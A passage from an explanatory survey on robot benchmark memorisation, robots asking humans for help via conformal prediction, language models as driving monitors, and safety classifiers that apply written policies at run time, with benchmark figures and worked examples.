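Researchers often test robot models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere. The usual procedure favours high scores. *MemoryVLA* (2025), for example, tested its model every 1,000 training steps, with 50 attempts at each task, and reported the best result.

High scores on the robotics benchmark LIBERO are weak evidence that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects. According to *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), success rates above 90% largely reflect memorised links between the training scenes and particular movements. If a bowl is always in the same place during training, a robot can learn to reach for that place without using the word "bowl" or looking for one. It will then reach for the same place when someone moves the bowl, replaces it with a kettle or asks for the cup beside it.

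A fair test has to change the object or the instruction and check whether the robot's movement changes to match. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each robot model's results under altered conditions with its results under normal ones. This matters because a model whose score drops from 95% to 60% depends much more on familiar conditions than one whose score drops from 65% to 60%.

### Robots that ask for help

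A robot that is unsure can ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to choose their next action. The language model gives each possible action a probability, and a statistical method called conformal prediction decides which actions remain plausible. In its basic form it has three steps:

1. Collect n example tasks for which the right action is known. For each task, record the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right action.
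2. Choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q.
3. For a new task, keep every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help.

Suppose there are 99 example tasks and the acceptable error rate is 10%. The method takes the 90th-lowest score, which might be 0.7, so it keeps actions with a probability of at least 30%. Someone tells the robot to put "the cup" in the microwave when there is a metal cup and a ceramic one. If the model gives them 41% and 48%, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If only the ceramic cup is there and gets 92%, the robot goes ahead without asking.

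With this method, the remaining actions include the right one in at least 90% of tasks on average. But that holds only if the new tasks are of the same kind as the examples. If all the examples involved cups and bowls, the guarantee doesn't cover a kitchen with a pressure cooker. The model can also be so confident in a wrong action for an unfamiliar object that only that action remains, and the robot doesn't ask for help. And if the right action isn't among the original options, changing the cut-off can't add it.

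Asking for help also requires someone to answer in time. A kitchen robot can usually wait, but a car travelling at 44 mph needs help immediately. During its one-second delay, Uber's system in effect relied on the driver to help, but it didn't alert her, and she was looking at her phone. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and tend to watch less closely the more reliable it is.

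### Language models as monitors

A general language model that accepts images could monitor the road and warn of anything unusual without a list of hazards. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 such models on 1,709 dashcam clips of rare events, including collisions, near misses and vehicles out of control. In one test, each model had to determine whether the clip showed an unusual or dangerous event and explain why.

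GPT-5, the best model in this test, flagged an event in 97.8% of the clips, but only 46.5% of its explanations matched what had happened. Some models described vehicles or actions that were not in the clip, and others described a collision as a near miss. When the researchers asked for a description of the clip without mentioning danger, GPT-5 described the event correctly in 31.2% of cases. Models trained specifically for driving did much worse, averaging at most 10% across the questions. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer general models may do better.

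Every clip contained an event, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, which makes the 97.8% less impressive. Manalu and colleagues did not measure how often GPT-5 raises false alarms on ordinary driving, which we would also need to know to judge whether it would make a useful monitor.

Even a low false-alarm rate could be a problem. The clips last 7.7 seconds on average, so 10,000 of them are about 21 hours of driving. Suppose one of them contains a real hazard, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. It would then give about 100 false alarms for one real one, or nearly five an hour, and any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. That is ten times the threshold in the braking rule, so the vehicle would stop at every alarm. Few passengers would accept that, which suggests that the rule's fixed penalty for an unnecessary stop is too low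 when the stops are frequent.

Speed is another limitation. *Vision and Language* (2026) suggests using language to express uncertainty and assess risk on the road, but cautions that large language models can be too slow or expensive to run as often as a vehicle's path-planning software. At 44 mph, a vehicle travels about 40 metres in the two seconds a model might take to answer. Such a monitor is better suited to decisions that can wait a few seconds, such as slowing down near something odd or calling a remote operator. Emergency braking would still depend on a faster obstacle detector.

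## Content moderation with categories written at run time

Safety classifiers for chatbots and online platforms have changed in much the same way as object detectors. Older ones have a trained output for each forbidden category, such as hate speech or sexual content. Newer ones receive the forbidden categories as a written policy, which serves the same purpose as a detector's query set. The policy is supplied with the text or image to judge, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the classifier.

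A moderation system with a fixed list of categories can perform poorly on harms outside that list. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's moderation service of the time on prompts about weapons and drugs, for which it had no categories. On a measure close to average precision, it scored 0.035 for weapons and 0.085 for drugs. Ranking the prompts at random would have given about 0.02 and 0.07. Their own model, Llama Guard, scored 0.798 and 0.944, but it had trained on both categories.

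### One request, step by step

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, set the pattern for later systems. In one of its example requests, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The request has four parts:

1. The task line specifies whose messages to judge, in this case the assistant's.
2. The policy lists numbered categories, including "Criminal Planning", and describes what each one forbids and allows.
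3. The conversation follows.
4. The last part sets the answer format: "safe" or "unsafe", then the numbers of any violated categories.

Llama Guard labels the assistant's reply "unsafe" and gives the number of the criminal planning category. If the task line specifies the user's message instead, the output is "safe", because the user only asked how to buy a tiger. The probability of the first word also serves as a score, so an operator can choose a stricter or looser cut-off.

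The only reason Llama Guard gives is the category number. *GSPR* (2025) uses a very similar request but asks the model to reason step by step before its verdict. In the tiger example, the reasoning might be that the assistant recommends theft, which the policy forbids. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, has a slow mode that checks the rules one at a time, marks each as "hit", "not hit" or "not applicable", and names the violated rule.

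These models process the policy together with the content, so the policy can include conditions and exceptions. For example, it can ban sexual content but allow anatomy in medical answers.

### Training a model to use the policy

A language model may classify content by a general idea of harm instead of the policy. Inan and colleagues countered this by altering their training examples. In some, they removed categories from the policy that the content didn't violate. In others, they removed every category it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". The tiger conversation, for example, would become "safe" if the line on criminal planning were removed from the policy.

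*Shieldstral* (2026) turns each rule into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model computes a value for each answer and applies softmax to turn the values into probabilities. If the values are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", "yes" gets 88%, and the content counts as a violation because this is above 50%. As in SigLIP, each category is judged independently. During training, the model sees the same harmful text with a question it matches and with one about a closely related category, which works like a hard negative, so the model can't succeed just by recognising that the text is harmful.

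### Rules held out of training

Llama Guard was tested on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which follows a different policy from the one it was trained on. It scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the request also included descriptions and a few examples of each category. OpenAI's moderation service, which was trained for its own categories, scored 0.856. The test was fairly easy because the two policies overlap a great deal, so Llama Guard had already trained on much of what OpenAI's policy forbids.

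Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, made a harder test. They trained models on 40,000 policies built from about 5,000 rules, many of them business rules such as "Do not give discounts". The test, DynaBench, has 543 hand-designed cases, and none of its rules appear in the training policies. The scores are F1, which falls with both missed violations and false alarms:

| Model | F1 on new rules |
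|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, before DynaGuard's training | 60.7% |
| WildGuard, trained on fixed harm categories | 20.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1% |

The researchers put all the rules under a single extra category called "Policy Violations", which probably hurt Llama Guard 3's performance. Even so, DynaGuard's lead over the general models shows that training on many different rules helps a model apply new ones.

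Another experiment in the same paper compares this kind of training with training on the harm categories themselves. Hoover and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on different data and tested it on DynaBench and on WildGuard's test of harmful content:

| Training data | Harmful content (F1) | New rules (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| no further training | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| harm categories | 79.6% | 33.3% |
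| DynaBench rules | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| both, with twice as many examples | 74.5% | 71.8% |

Training on the DynaBench rules, without any examples from the standard safety datasets, raised the harmful-content score by 27 points. Training on the safety datasets raised it by 39 but hardly helped with new rules. The gap of nearly 12 points is a rough measure of how much worse a model does when it has only a written description of a category, though the safety datasets included WildGuard's own training examples, which resemble its test. Also, like food in the SAM 3 experiment, the harms were missing only from the later training, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a harm that people have hardly written about.

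*Shieldstral* reports a higher F1 score, 91.3%, on a separate test set of 52 narrow categories and the broader groups they belong to. Some of these categories, such as physical violence, are certainly familiar from training. A language model wrote the test texts. The test mainly measures whether the model can tell related harms apart.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, comes in two sizes and reasons about a policy before labelling a text. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), models judged each text under several policies at once. The larger version got every verdict right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the model it was built from. A model can get most verdicts right and still score below 50% on this measure. With five policies and independent errors,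 one that got 86% of single verdicts right would score 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Verdicts that don't follow the policy

A model can give the right verdict without using the policy, because its training has already taught it to reject most forbidden content. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by deleting only the rule that a piece of content violated, which changes the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B switched its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard switched in only 36%.

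DynaGuard's specialised training may therefore have strengthened its habits as well as its accuracy. On another test, reordering the rules alone also lowered its accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues were presenting a competing model, LPG, trained on varied rule lists. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG was barely more accurate than DynaGuard (72.2% against 71.8%), so the problem remains largely unsolved.

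Such habits might catch a harm the policy's author forgot. But an operator can't rely on that, and the same habits can block content the operator has decided to allow.

### Images under changing rules

*LlavaGuard* (2024) applied the approach to images. The model returns a safety rating, a category and a written rationale, and can change a rating from "unsafe" to "safe" when someone relaxes the policy. The paper also reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision rated nearly all images safe. Later tests in *SingGuard* partly support this finding. On pictures of weapons, Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.3%, compared with 91.6% for LlavaGuard, though it did much better on sexual images.

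Written categories are especially attractive for images because harmful pictures are hard to collect. *SafeVision* (2025) adds a category using a policy and a few examples described in text, with no new pictures. But training on one policy can make a model worse at following others. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained models on one of five policies and tested them on all five. After ordinary training on the policy at one extreme, a model labelled everything safe and scored 0% on the other four. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts instead of having the model copy labelled answers, transferred better to other policies from the same data.

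Newer benchmarks, such as *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), therefore test models on the same image under different rules. *SingGuard*'s benchmark includes 2,000 cases with added or removed rules, and half of the cases should be judged "unsafe". With changed rules, *SingGuard*'s model averaged 74.2% accuracy in slow mode, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar size. Guessing would get about half of the 2,000 cases right, and the model still gets about a quarter wrong, so people need to check its work.

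### A new kind of harm

Suppose teenagers start jumping off their families' garage roofs and posting videos of it. A local forum moderates posts using Llama Guard's six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. Someone posts, "Garage jump on Saturday, who's in?" The teenagers don't want to get hurt and aren't planning a crime, so the right verdict under this policy is "safe".

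A "safe" label means only that a post breaks none of the rules listed in the policy. *SingGuard* acknowledges that risks the active policy doesn't cover may be labelled safe. This error may be harder to notice than an image classifier calling a deer a "dog" because it has no label for deer. An operator could add a general question such as "Is this content harmful?", but the answer would then depend on what the model has learned to treat as harmful.

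Once a moderator notices the trend, they can describe it in a new line using familiar words, even if "garage jump" never occurred in pre-training. The table shows the correct verdicts for four invented posts under two versions of that line. The hasty version is "Do not mention jumping off roofs." The careful version is "Do not encourage people to jump off roofs. Warnings, news and professional training are allowed."

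| Post | No line | Hasty line | Careful line |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Garage jump on Saturday, who's in?" | passes | blocked | blocked |
| "My son broke his ankle doing the garage jump. Please talk to your kids." | passes | blocked | passes |
| "Our firefighters practised roof jumps today." | passes | blocked | passes |
| a stunt performer's film of a roof jump | passes | blocked | unclear |

The hastily written line blocks the parent's warning, which may be the most useful of the four posts. The carefully written line doesn't settle whether to block the stunt film, so the model still has to classify it, and a model may misapply either line.

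As with the driving monitor, most alarms can be false even at a low error rate, because the new harm is rare. Suppose 50 of 100,000 daily posts promote the jump. If the model catches 40 of them but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other posts, it blocks about 540 posts, and only about 7% of those promote the jump. The forum could find this out in advance by running the new line on last week's posts and having someone review the posts it would have blocked.

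False alarms also depend on the type of content. Nvidia's model, which Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) present in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, wrongly flagged 3% of harmless images on average across three collections. Most of these errors came from documents such as forms, which can look like private information.

### What a same-day rule costs

Speed is the main advantage of a written policy. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, operators can put a changed rule into use within hours instead of weeks. To detect the garage jump, a trained classifier would need thousands of labelled posts that don't exist yet. Even a mediocre rule is useful in the meantime, especially if it sends posts to a person for review instead of deleting them.

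Writing the rule takes more skill than naming the category. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts a full policy from a short description of the subject. Models did better with these drafts than with definitions alone, and in several subjects they did about as well as with policies written by experts. However, Hoover and colleagues found that Qwen3, the general model they started from, became less accurate as the number of rules in a policy grew from one to more than 40.

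Reasoning makes the checks much slower. In tests by Li and colleagues on one graphics processor, Qwen3-4B took 0.24 seconds per case without reasoning and 8.4 seconds with it. If each processor handled one post at a time, checking a million posts a day would need about 3 such processors without reasoning and 97 with it. Handling many posts at once would reduce both numbers. Maginative reports that OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning in recent launches.

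The extra time doesn't always improve the verdicts. Singh and colleagues' model had an average F1 of 0.85 on custom policies both with and without reasoning. The deleted-rule test suggests that reasoning helps more when a policy differs from what the model is used to. Reasoning also gives a reviewer something to check, although OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

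*SingGuard* has a mode that saves time by reasoning only when the model's first answer is uncertain. This could fail for a new rule if patterns learned in training make the model confident in a wrong answer, so its developers designed part of the training to make the later reasoning depend less on the first answer.

OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its slower internal model should examine. This keeps costs down, but if the classifiers cover only the old categories, they may never send the slower model a post about the garage jump. The operator would then have to change the classifiers too, or send the slower model a random sample of all posts.
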